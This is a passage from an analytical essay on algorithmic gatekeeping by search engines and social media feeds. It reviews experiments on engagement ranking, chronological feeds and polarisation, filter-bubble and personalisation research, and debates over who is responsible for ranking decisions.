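Also in 2015, Philip Napoli, a scholar of media policy, argued that platforms had escaped the standards applied to earlier media. American broadcasters were obliged to serve the public interest, which could include airing a certain amount of news or programmes about local concerns. Facebook and Google insisted that they were technology companies, and Napoli suspected that they did so partly to avoid discussion of such obligations.

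A notion of the public interest did develop for platforms, but Napoli calls it restrictive and individualist. It is restrictive because it mostly lists what platforms should not do, such as misusing personal data or distributing pornography, and includes little about what they should provide. It is individualist because it requires only that platforms let people make their own choices, and leaves citizens responsible if they end up badly informed.

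This stems from a change in who does the selecting. Newspaper editors have a professional norm of serving the public, even when they fall short of it. Engineers have taken over part of the editors' work without adopting that norm, and they judge a ranking by measures such as clicks and time spent. Napoli wants regulation or professional codes of conduct to bring news values into the design of algorithms. In *Social Media and the Public Interest*, Napoli (2019) goes further and argues that social media are news media with a fundamental obligation to the public.

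One can reply that editors often did little to deserve this respect. Gieber's wire editors mostly worried about keeping the printers supplied, whatever their professional norms. One could also argue that giving people the posts they choose is less patronising than giving them the posts an expert thinks they need. This second reply assumes that an engagement ranking gives people what they choose, which researchers can test by asking them.

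### What people engage with and what they say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order and without being told which list it came from. The researchers did not change anyone's feed, so the study was an audit combined with a survey, unlike the experiments described below.

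The political tweets the algorithm selected were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations on each measure. (A standard deviation measures how much values typically vary.) The largest difference was in anger, which was 0.75 standard deviations higher. Readers also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological feed's, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's earlier internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. The ranking therefore increased use of the site while showing people political tweets that they said they wanted less. This undermines the argument that engagement ranking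 respects individual choice, although people may also give survey answers that flatter them.

Asking people what they want might not satisfy Napoli either. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about 20 tweets for each person by stated preference and kept the top ten. This list contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Few of the 20 tweets may have come from civil opponents whom people would be glad to read, but a platform choosing from millions of posts might find more.

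### Turning the algorithm off

Critics of engagement ranking have often proposed a return to chronological feeds. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested such feeds on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the normal algorithm. The researchers had expected chronological feeds to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

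Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil language. But the study found no significant change in polarisation over issues, hostility towards the other party or political knowledge.

The dispute over this result began with the comparison group. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Their experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so for part of that time it compared chronological feeds with this modified algorithm rather than Facebook's usual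 one.

Bagchi and colleagues used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the effect of Meta's measures. From election day, 3 November, until the following March, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than usual. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content had been 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the two measurements were comparable and the drop had applied throughout the experiment, removing it would reduce that difference to about 22 per cent, roughly half its size. This estimate is rough because the studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop covers only the last 50 or so of the experiment's 90 days. However, election falsehoods were probably spreading faster than usual at the time, which would hide part of the effect of Meta's measures.

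*Science*, which had published the experiment, printed this criticism with an editorial saying that the emergency measures might have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The criticism most weakens the claim that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation. It weakens the finding about attitudes less, because people with chronological feeds saw considerably more untrustworthy content and their opinions still did not measurably change. It also means that nobody knows what the experiment would have found if it had compared chronological feeds with the algorithm Facebook uses in a normal month.

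Other experiments from the same project also changed what people saw without measurably changing their attitudes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) describes an experiment that reduced content from politically like-minded sources, which otherwise made up most of what active users saw. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks before the election had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that cut exposure to sources of repeated misinformation by about 70 per cent, with no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of such content.

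Because these results all come from the same company's platforms during the same election, they are not independent confirmations. Americans could hardly avoid news about that election elsewhere, so changing one source may have mattered less than it would have at a quieter time.

### Moving only the hostile posts

Tucker and Allen (2025) observe in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that companies rarely agree to take part in experiments like these. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran one without the company's cooperation. Their 1,256 participants, all American Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feeds and reordered the posts before they appeared on screen.

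A preprint of the study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants saw. The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension did not change the order of posts for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts far down the feeds of half the 727 people in one experiment, and added hostile posts to the feeds of half the 529 people in the other. The remaining participants kept their normal feeds.

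Participants rated their feelings towards the other party before and after the experiments, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than those with normal feeds, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. But two degrees out of a hundred is a small change for any one person, and it matches three years of the trend partly because the national average moves slowly. The estimates were also imprecise, with plausible values from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first experiment.

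The first experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent and the second raised it by only 23 per cent, yet the effects were about the same size. If every hostile post did equal harm, the first experiment should have had the larger effect. Chance may explain the discrepancy, since the estimates have such wide ranges. The added posts may also have had more effect than the ones people were used to, since the researchers took them from other participants' feeds.

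Answers to questions inserted in the feed showed that hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder as they read, but these effects had faded by the final survey, the day after the study ended. The researchers do not know how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted. They found no significant change in how often people liked or reposted, or in how long they spent on X. Platforms might therefore be able to demote hostile posts at little commercial cost, although a larger study could still find a small cost.

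### Turning the algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, noticed that earlier studies had mostly taken the algorithm away from people who were used to it. In 2023 X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. They paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. Of these, 3,759 had previously used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 the chronological one.

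The table gives the percentage of people in each group at the end of the study.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

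Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions on these questions and led them to give more priority to issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. Switching it off had no significant effect on people's positions or priorities. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

Browser data from several hundred participants help to explain the shift. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 per cent in the chronological feed to 17.1 per cent, and raised the share of liberal posts by much less. It may have leaned this way before Musk bought Twitter. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Twitter staff and academics gave about two million users chronological feeds and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning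 politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones.

The largest change in political content was in its sources. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed to 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, while posts from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. This matters for gatekeeping even if no reader changes an opinion, because people had chosen to follow many of these news outlets and the ranking gave most of the outlets' places in the feed to other accounts.

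Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Accounts that users follow also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the algorithm off does not remove them. To check this explanation, the researchers looked at what participants' chronological feeds would have shown at the end of the study. Among participants who started with chronological feeds, those switched to the algorithm would have seen 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those who were never switched.

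The explanation is plausible, but the difference could also reflect who had chosen each feed. People who had made the effort to select the chronological feed may respond differently to new content. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it. The sample was also too small to compare subgroups reliably, although the shift seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

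### Why some studies found a change in attitudes

The results differ partly because the experiments changed different things. A chronological feed alters many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In the study by Guess and colleagues, people saw less incivility on Facebook but more politics and more untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to increase hostility, and in one experiment they removed nearly all of them from view. They found a change in feelings towards the other party and Gauthier and colleagues did not, perhaps because the difference in hostile content between X's two feeds is probably much smaller than the difference the extension created.

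The studies also asked about different attitudes at different times. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to individual tweets as people read them, which may capture a passing irritation. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, an account of the 2026 study, suggests that opinions about a current court case can shift within weeks, whereas party loyalty may take much longer. People learn about new events partly through their feeds, but most American adults chose a party long before they joined X.

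The effect of changing a feed may also depend on which feed people had before. If feeds have a lasting effect through the accounts people follow, the algorithm could have kept influencing participants in the Meta experiments after it was removed. Gauthier and colleagues find some support for this in studies that paid people to leave Facebook, which removes the followed accounts as well. In a 2018 study, leaving reduced political polarisation. In a similar study in 2020, it reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

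These results don't show that turning on Facebook's algorithm would change anyone's opinions, because X carries more politics than most platforms and its algorithm in 2023 favoured one side. An algorithm that promoted both sides equally, or mainly promoted non-political posts, might have no political effect. The experiments are therefore less contradictory than their headlines suggest, but there are too few to say which of these differences matters most.

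### What a null result leaves open

An effect can be too small for an experiment to detect and still matter in a large population. Tufekci describes an experiment on 61 million Facebook users during the 2010 congressional elections. Facebook showed users a message encouraging them to vote, in some cases with pictures of friends who had already voted. The researchers estimated that this led 340,000 more people to vote, or about one for every 180 people in the experiment. A study of 20,000 people could easily miss an effect of this size. Tufekci adds that 340,000 is more than four times the number of votes that decided the 2016 presidential election, but the comparison is misleading unless the extra voters all favour the same candidate and live in the states that decide the result.

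The experiments also do not measure how the algorithm changes what people write. Milli and colleagues call such changes "general equilibrium" effects, a term from economics for effects that work through the whole system. If a platform rewards anger, politicians and publishers have a reason to write angrier posts, and someone who switches the algorithm off for three months still sees those posts in a chronological feed. Both groups are exposed to this effect, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

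There is some evidence that publishers respond in this way. Tufekci describes how Upworthy, a site that set out to make political content spread on Facebook, came to produce many feel-good stories because people readily liked them. When Facebook changed its algorithm to penalise sites that used such methods, Upworthy's traffic fell by half. A change like that gives publishers a strong reason to adapt, which an experiment on the feeds of a few thousand volunteers does not.

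People also influence one another. If posts selected by the algorithm persuade one member of a family, the others may hear the argument at dinner, whichever feed they have. A comparison between individuals would then underestimate the total effect, because some of it also reaches people without the algorithmic feed.

Given these uncertainties, critics of social media cannot assume that the hidden effects are large or harmful. If people grow tired of angry posts, for example, publishers might eventually gain more by writing calmer ones. Measuring the effect on a society would require changing the feed for whole towns or countries and comparing them with similar places where it stayed the same. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, the change reached almost everyone at about the same time, so researchers studying the consequences had surveys but no unaffected group for comparison.

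## Personalisation, and whether people still see the same information

Newspaper readers can assume that their neighbours could have seen the same front page. Personalisation removes this common starting point, and some critics fear that it leaves each person with only the information that suits them. The law professor Eric Goldman expected personalisation to be beneficial because it would give more websites a chance to rank first. Both predictions depend on how much results differ from person to person, and search results turned out to differ less than either side expected.

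### How two people get different results

Google introduced personalised search in 2004 and extended it to everybody on 4 December 2009. CircleID's *Personalized Search Opacity* (2009) reported that Google would from then on use past searches to adjust results even for people who had not signed in, unless they opted out. Google recognised them by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in the browser. The search journalist Danny Sullivan called this "the biggest change that has ever happened in search engines" and was surprised at how few people noticed.

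A search engine can also use a person's language, previous query and location, which it estimates from the computer's internet address. In 2012, researchers in Boston searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters. The second search returned the Boston shop and a page about whether the chain had a shop in Hawaii. That page would not have appeared if they had searched only for the chain.

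In 2014, Facebook's feed took into account how often people visited the site, which friends they interacted with and which websites' links they had clicked on. Platforms also use the behaviour of other people they judge to be similar to a user, and the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie calls the groups they create this way "calculated publics".

Search results can differ for reasons unrelated to the user. Google constantly updates its index, its data centres may hold slightly different versions, and it tests changes on only some users. Two friends who compare their screens therefore cannot tell how much of the difference is due to personalisation.

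### A bubble nobody chose

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about personalised news before Google adopted it. In *Republic.com* (2001), he argued that a democracy needs people to come across material they would not have chosen, and to share some experiences. His main concern was people who use the internet to select only what they already agree with. The result is usually called an "echo chamber", in which people hear only from the like-minded.

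In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser shifted the concern from people's choices to the software. He defines the bubble as the "unique universe of information" that personalised filters create for each of us, and argues that it differs from partisan media in three ways. Each person is alone in it, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. It is invisible, because Google does not tell people what it has assumed about them. And people enter it without choosing to, unlike when they turn on Fox News.

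In Pariser's best-known example, he asked two friends to search for "BP" in the spring of 2010, when oil was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico from a well the company operated. Both were educated, left-leaning women in the north-eastern United States. One got links about the oil spill on her first page of results, while the other got investment information and nothing about the spill except an advertisement from BP.

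The example is memorable but weak as evidence. It involves one query and two people, with no check on how much their results would have differed anyway. If one of them had just looked up a share price, that search alone might have affected the next. Pariser's political examples are weaker still, because he suggests only that an environmental activist and an oil executive "might" get different results for "proof of climate change". He did notice that links from his conservative friends stopped appearing on his Facebook, which he attributed to clicking on them less often than on his progressive friends' links.

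### More than one winner

In *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, written before Google personalised everyone's results, Goldman (2008) saw the use of one ranking for all users as the problem. An engine that gives everyone the same list has to suit the majority, so people with unusual interests get worse results. A single ranking also puts one result first for each query, and popularity-based ranking helps keep it there.

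Goldman argues that personalisation gives a query several "top" results, each for different searchers, so one site's gain need not be another's loss. The engine also has to give less weight to popularity to make room for evidence about the individual, so results depend more on the searcher's preferences and less on those of the engineers. Goldman cites a Microsoft researcher who called it "just brain dead" for an engine to give two people the same results. Pariser, however, regretted the loss of a "standard Google" that did so.

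Goldman and Pariser could both be right because they are concerned with different things. Suppose a hundred people search for "garden birds" and each reads two pages. If everyone gets the same ranking, they may all read the same two. If the engine favours local sites, each person still reads two pages, but together they might read fifty. More publishers then have an audience, as Goldman hopes, and the readers have less in common, as Sunstein fears. This example leaves open whether the pages merely confirm what each person already thinks.

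Goldman assumes that a person's past clicks are a good guide to what would serve them now, although he concedes in a footnote that personalisation may create self-reinforcing flows of information. Pariser assumes that the same clicks reveal people's politics and strongly affect what they see. Neither had tested his assumption. Germano and Sobbrio's model allows for both the hopes and the fears about personalisation, since separate rankings can either spread or contain misinformation.

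### How much Google's results differed

Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), found a way to separate personalisation from other causes of differences in search results. They paid 200 Americans with Google accounts to run the same 80 searches through the researchers' server. For each search, the server also sent the same query from two new accounts with almost no history. Personal history could not explain differences between the two new accounts' results, so the researchers used those differences to measure background noise. Results differed between a paid user and a new account 11.7 percentage points more often than between the two new accounts.

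Most of this seemed to come from location. The most personalised queries included the names of shops such as Gap and Home Depot, which returned people's local branches, though "greece" and "human rights" were also on the list. Factual queries such as "what is gout" were among the least personalised.

The researchers then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time. Being signed in changed the order of some results, and an account that appeared to be in another state typically got one different result out of ten. Age, sex and browser made no measurable difference, and neither did a month of searching, clicking or browsing like a member of a particular demographic group. In one test from Hannak and colleagues' extended 2017 version, an account ran news searches 24 times a day for 30 days and clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared in the top ten, but Fox News did not move up in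 the results.

A month of simulated clicks may reveal less than years of clicks by a real person. The comparison with real users only partly addresses this limitation, because Google disabled some personalisation on the type of connection they had to use, although a pilot test suggested that this made little difference. All the data come from 2012 and 2013, and Hannak and colleagues warn that such findings may be accurate only for a short time.

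Measured personalisation also depends on which results are used for comparison. *You can't see what you can't see* (2019) cites an earlier test in which only 53 per cent of results appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. The unpersonalised results came through Startpage and Tor, services that hide the searcher's identity and location. If Google gets a searcher's country wrong, the results can change completely. Hannak and colleagues saw this when nine of the 22 computers they had rented in Virginia began to receive British links, apparently because Google had wrongly located them in the United Kingdom. Much of the difference in the earlier test may therefore be due to location rather than personal tastes.

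These findings count against the idea that Google gave each person a separate version of politics, as does the later browser study by Robertson and colleagues, which found little partisan difference in what Google showed people. The findings also count against Goldman's argument, because Hannak and colleagues found the least personalisation in the highest positions, which get most of the clicks. Several local shops can each come first in their own city, as he predicted, but a query such as "what is gout" still has much the same top result everywhere.

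### Friends, ranking and choice at Facebook

The filter bubble claim was more likely to hold for feeds, because they depend so heavily on past behaviour. Three Facebook researchers, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, tested it with the company's data in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. They tracked links to news about politics and world affairs for six months from July 2014, and classified each article by the politics of the people who shared it.

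They then followed the articles through the stages at which opposing views could drop out. The table gives the percentage of these articles that came from the other side. The last two rows are approximate figures calculated from the ratios the researchers reported.

| Articles | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45 | 40 |
| Shared by the person's friends | 24 | 35 |
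| Shown after ranking | 23 | 34 |
| Clicked on | 21 | 30 |

The choice of friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals. Ranking then made people slightly less likely to see an article from the other side than one from their own, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. When they did see one, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on it, and conservatives 17 per cent. (The summary that *Science* printed with the paper gives quite different figures of 15 and 70 per cent, which do not match the text.)

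Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limit exposure to opposing views more than algorithms do. Their figures support this for conservatives, but for liberals, ranking had a slightly larger effect than individual choices. In headlines collected by Noema, news outlets nevertheless largely reported that Facebook had cleared its algorithm.

The internet researcher Christian Sandvig called it the "not our fault" study. Sandvig read the results as evidence that the algorithm adds modestly to people's existing tendency to select what they agree with, so he thought it made little sense to compare the two. A post on The Society Pages likewise calls the two effects "additive". Fortune (2015) quoted a comparison with a restaurant that, when asked about trans fats in a new dish, points out that an old dish contains them too.

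The effects of ranking and of people's own choices are also hard to separate. Sandvig (2015), in *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study*, noted from the appendix to Bakshy and colleagues' paper that a link at the top of the feed was about 10 to 15 per cent more likely to get a click than the same link in fortieth place. Bakshy and colleagues adjusted for position when they estimated the effect of choice, but no such adjustment can remove the influence of earlier clicks on today's ranking, or of earlier rankings on which friends a person still hears from.

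The sample drew as much criticism. Only 9 per cent of users state their politics on their profiles, a figure given in the appendix but not the article. Hargittai (2015), in *Why doesn’t Science publish important methods info prominently?*, objected that the journal had given such a basic limitation so little prominence. People who state their politics may well treat political news differently from those who don't, and nobody outside Facebook could repeat the analysis on the rest. Bakshy acknowledged the limitation to Quartz and said that the team had used everyone for whom they could answer the question.

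Another finding in the paper received less attention. Users' friends shared political and world news with them about 3.8 billion times, and these links appeared on their screens 903 million times. Roughly three-quarters of what friends shared therefore never reached the user, either because of the ranking or because people stopped scrolling. This is far more important as gatekeeping than a tilt of a few per cent, but it is background in a study of political balance.

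The results also became outdated quickly. Lazer (2015), in *The rise of the social algorithm*, a commentary published with the study, pointed out that Facebook had announced three major changes to its feed in April 2015, after the data were collected.

A later study, *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), avoided the problem of the 9 per cent by using aggregate data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues worked with Meta to measure segregation, meaning how far conservatives and liberals see different news. Segregation was high in the news that people could have seen, higher in what the feed showed them and highest in what they engaged with. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no equivalent on the liberal side, and it contained most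 of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false.

This looks much more like a bubble than the earlier results do, but the algorithm was only one cause. Facebook pages and groups, which people mostly choose to follow or join, contributed more to the segregation than friends' posts did. Segregation was also higher when measured by article rather than by website, because liberals and conservatives may read different articles from the same newspaper.

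### What else people read

A person with a one-sided Facebook feed may still watch television news and read a newspaper's website. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen therefore studied all the news sources people used. In surveys from several countries, published in 2018, they found that people who came across news on social media while doing other things used more news sources than people who did not use social media. People who searched for news were also more likely than others to use both left-leaning and right-leaning sources.

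Fletcher and Nielsen call this "automated serendipity". *The Democratizing Effects of Search Engine Use* (Lev-On, 2008) gives an example. In 2002, an engineer demonstrating fast internet access to a son of the Chinese leader Jiang Zemin typed the leader's name into Google. The first result was titled "Evil Jiang Zemin". A ranking fully adapted to the son's sympathies would not have put that page first.

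People who use many ways to find news may simply be more interested in it, and surveys depend on what people remember. Fletcher and Nielsen, with Antonis Kalogeropoulos, later repeated the comparison using web browsing records from the United Kingdom. People who reached news through search engines, social media and aggregators (sites that collect news from many publishers) again had more diverse news diets than those who went directly to news sites, but partisan outlets were also more prominent in those diets. For example, someone who reads the BBC and adds two strongly partisan sites has a diet that is both more varied and more partisan.

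### Why the measurements disagree

Whether researchers find echo chambers depends largely on their method. David Hartmann and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles. Studies that used computational methods to examine who connects with whom often found echo chambers, while those that examined what people were exposed to, or surveyed their whole media use, tended not to. Both results can be accurate, because a person may talk only to allies about politics and still read what opponents write.

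Studies also disagree because they measure different groups. If 5 per cent of users live almost entirely on partisan news and the rest read a mixture or hardly any, a study that averages across the whole population will find little isolation, while a study of the most active political accounts will find a lot. Browsing records are more accurate than people's memories of what they read, but they often cover only one platform or computer, and they omit what people hear at work or on the radio.

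Newer audits have found more personalisation of politics in feeds than Hannak and colleagues found in search. Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara (2025) ran 120 automated accounts on X for six weeks during the 2024 American election and examined recommended posts from accounts that the test accounts did not follow. Left-leaning and right-leaning accounts both saw more from their own side and less from the other. X also concentrated attention on a few popular accounts for everybody, and the feeds of new accounts leaned right. These results give some support to Pariser's claim but very little to Goldman's, since a few accounts remained prominent in nearly all feeds despite personalisation. Automated accounts do not behave like people, though, so the size of the effect on real users is uncertain.

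Comparing users can also miss changes that affect all of them, such as the fall in posts from news organisations that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X. Variety and common knowledge can increase together, as they did in *The Washington Post*'s trial of generated answers.

Even where filter bubbles exist, they may not have the effects critics expect. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) showed nearly 9,000 people videos on a site resembling YouTube and deliberately slanted the recommendations for some of them. The slanted recommendations had only limited effects on their opinions about policy. However, the exposure was short, so the experiment did not test the effects of years of watching.

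Van Dalen, in *Algorithmic Gatekeeping for Professional Communicators* (2023), warns against treating algorithms as a scapegoat for polarisation, and much of the evidence supports this. The claim that Google puts each person in a separate political world has failed every good test so far. There is better evidence that social media feeds tend to add a little to the one-sidedness people create through the friends, pages and groups they choose. For a minority of heavily partisan users, the combined result can be close to isolation. Pariser was also right that people cannot see how a company has filtered their information, which would be true even if it filtered everyone's in the same way.

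## Who makes the decision

White could ask Mr. Gates why he had rejected a story, and Mr. Gates could usually give a reason. The owner of a bird site that ranks four-hundredth for "garden birds" has no such person to ask, because nobody at Google compared the page with the 399 above it. An engineer there could still explain how the ranking system works, and perhaps which signals counted against the site.

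This makes "gatekeeper" a doubtful word for Google, because gatekeepers in Lewin's theory have the power to decide what is "in" and what is "out", and by Nahon's definition they have discretion. Some scholars therefore attribute the decision to the users whose clicks are used in the ranking. Others argue that site owners and publishers share in it, that several parties make it in turn, or that nobody in particular makes it.

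### Clicks as votes

In *The Politics of Search*, Granka (2010), who was then at both Stanford University and Google, argues in detail that users influence search rankings. She observes that newspapers want to satisfy their readers but can't easily adjust their selection from one moment to the next. A search company sees at once which results people click on, how long they stay on a page and how they reword a query that did not work. It averages the clicks of everyone who has typed the same query, and if people keep choosing the third result over the first two, it may move that result up. Granka likens this to a democratic vote.

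Studies such as Hindman's found that a few sites get most of the traffic. In her view, total traffic "merely reflects mass tastes", which nobody should expect a search engine to change. To find out what an engine contributes, researchers would have to compare results query by query. Large sites may fill the results for "obama", while lesser-known ones have a chance of appearing for "obama health care plan".

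Schroeder builds on this argument in *Does Google shape what we know?*. He calls web search an "auto-demo-cracy", in which a machine rules but every search or click counts as a vote on what others should see. Google depends on these votes because it could not keep its results up to date without enough users. Schroeder thinks "gatekeeping" suits media that supply content, which Google hardly did when he wrote, so he prefers the term "monopoly of attention". He compares Google to a company that runs the whole electricity grid while other companies generate the power.

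Selecting content that others wrote is a poor reason to stop calling search engines and social media platforms gatekeepers. Mr. Gates, the standard example of a gatekeeper, wrote none of the stories he chose from, and search engines now write some answers themselves.

A more serious flaw in the comparison with voting is that the order of a ballot paper stays fixed during an election, while a search engine that learns from clicks moves popular results towards the top. Because of position bias, those results then collect more clicks. In the nine-site example of Germano and Sobbrio's model, this feedback raised a lone misleading site's share of clicks from a fifth to almost a third.

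Granka thinks this objection underestimates both searchers and search engines. The words on a page still affect its ranking, however many clicks it gets, and a top result that people quickly abandon may lose its place. She also cites the experiments with reversed lists, in which people often chose a result further down. But those experiments used ten results on a single page. They show that searchers can find a good page in tenth place, which does little to help a page in four-hundredth place that nobody sees.

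Engineers can allow for position bias, for example by treating a click on the tenth result as stronger evidence than a click on the first, but they have to decide how much stronger. They also decide whether thirty seconds on a page means that the reader was satisfied or confused. According to Culture Digitally's *Algorithm*, a draft essay on the term, someone also has to certify which results count as good in the examples used to train a system. The designers may do this themselves or accept what many users selected in the past. If they accept the users' choices, they have still decided to treat those choices as the standard.

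Even a perfect count of votes would not settle the older political argument of Introna and Nissenbaum, who worried that a market in search would pander to mass taste at the expense of sites that few people want but a democracy needs. Anyone who replies that rankings reflect mass taste accepts their description but denies that it matters.

Schroeder's position is closer to theirs than his terms suggest. He concedes that Google "is a gatekeeper in controlling visibility", although he thinks it mostly does so neutrally. He also admits that outsiders cannot check this. He writes that, for all he knows, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin is choosing each page of results for him, though he considers this very unlikely.

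### Power that nobody holds

Critics often call a search engine a black box, meaning that outsiders can only compare what goes in with what comes out. In *Networked Control*, Rieder (2005), who developed search tools as well as studying them, considered even this description too simple. He doubted that anyone could say where a search engine began and ended. Other people's programs already redrew Google's results as a network of linked points, and researchers had written software that reordered search results. Site owners had altered their pages to rank higher. The engine itself ran on operating systems and databases that had their own designers.

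Rieder replaced the images of the black box and the control centre with "black foam", a mass of bubbles without a clear edge, and a "control zone". He follows the sociologist Bruno Latour, who argues that an action belongs to an association of people and things, not to a person alone. Rieder sums up the situation as "there is power, but nobody has it", because he sees a search result as the joint product of the searcher, the software, the engineers, the site owners and many others.

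For most searches today, one company crawls the web, keeps the index, ranks the pages and designs the results page. Rieder had expected search engines to separate further into parts that different people could build and combine. But his observation that developers cannot predict what their system will do in a given case has become more accurate. The ranking system that X published in 2026 learns its patterns from users' behaviour rather than having engineers write them.

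Rieder still saw a great difference between software and a journalist. A journalist belongs to a culture and judges a source by perhaps hundreds of small criteria, many of them unspoken. She would never treat a company's publicity brochure like a statement from the United Nations. A search engine applies one short set of criteria to everything, and PageRank's include a theory of society, that a page with many links must be important. Modern rankers use far more evidence, including the standing of the source, and could probably distinguish the two. But a ranker applies its procedure until somebody changes it, while a journalist can set aside her usual criteria as soon as she meets a case they don't fit.

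If nobody has the power, it is hard to say who is responsible for its use. Rieder calls this paradoxical because political and ethical choices depend on somebody's ability to act.

Separating responsibility for a single result from responsibility for the rule resolves much of the difficulty. Nobody at Google chose to put the bird site in four-hundredth place, and it would be odd to blame anyone for it. But people at Google did choose to count links as evidence of importance, and they could foresee that this would hurt sites with few links. Many people contribute to a ranking, but only the company can change the rule, so it is responsible for the rule much as a parliament is responsible for a tax law, even though its members never look at anyone's tax return.

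Effects that nobody could foresee are a harder case. A company has a reasonable excuse the first time a system that learns from behaviour does something unexpected, but not once somebody has measured the effect. Since Gauthier and colleagues published their figures, for example, X has had reason to know that its algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news organisations in people's feeds, so leaving the ranking unchanged would be a decision.

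Rieder's proposed remedy also fits this view better than his slogan does. He would require search companies to open their indexes to the public, which makes sense only if those companies control something. He himself says that power can be diluted without being evenly spread, and that commercial interests hold too much of it.

### Is "the algorithm" an actor?

The sociologist of technology Malte Ziewitz doubts that we explain anything by saying that the algorithm makes the decision, as people often do when they accept that no person makes it. Ziewitz (2016), in *Governing Algorithms*, describes a conference at New York University where scholars had discussed the power of algorithms for two days. Near the end, a young man said that it had all been extremely interesting, but asked what an algorithm actually was. A few weeks before the conference, Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz (2013), in *Governing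 Algorithms*, had similarly asked what algorithms "do".

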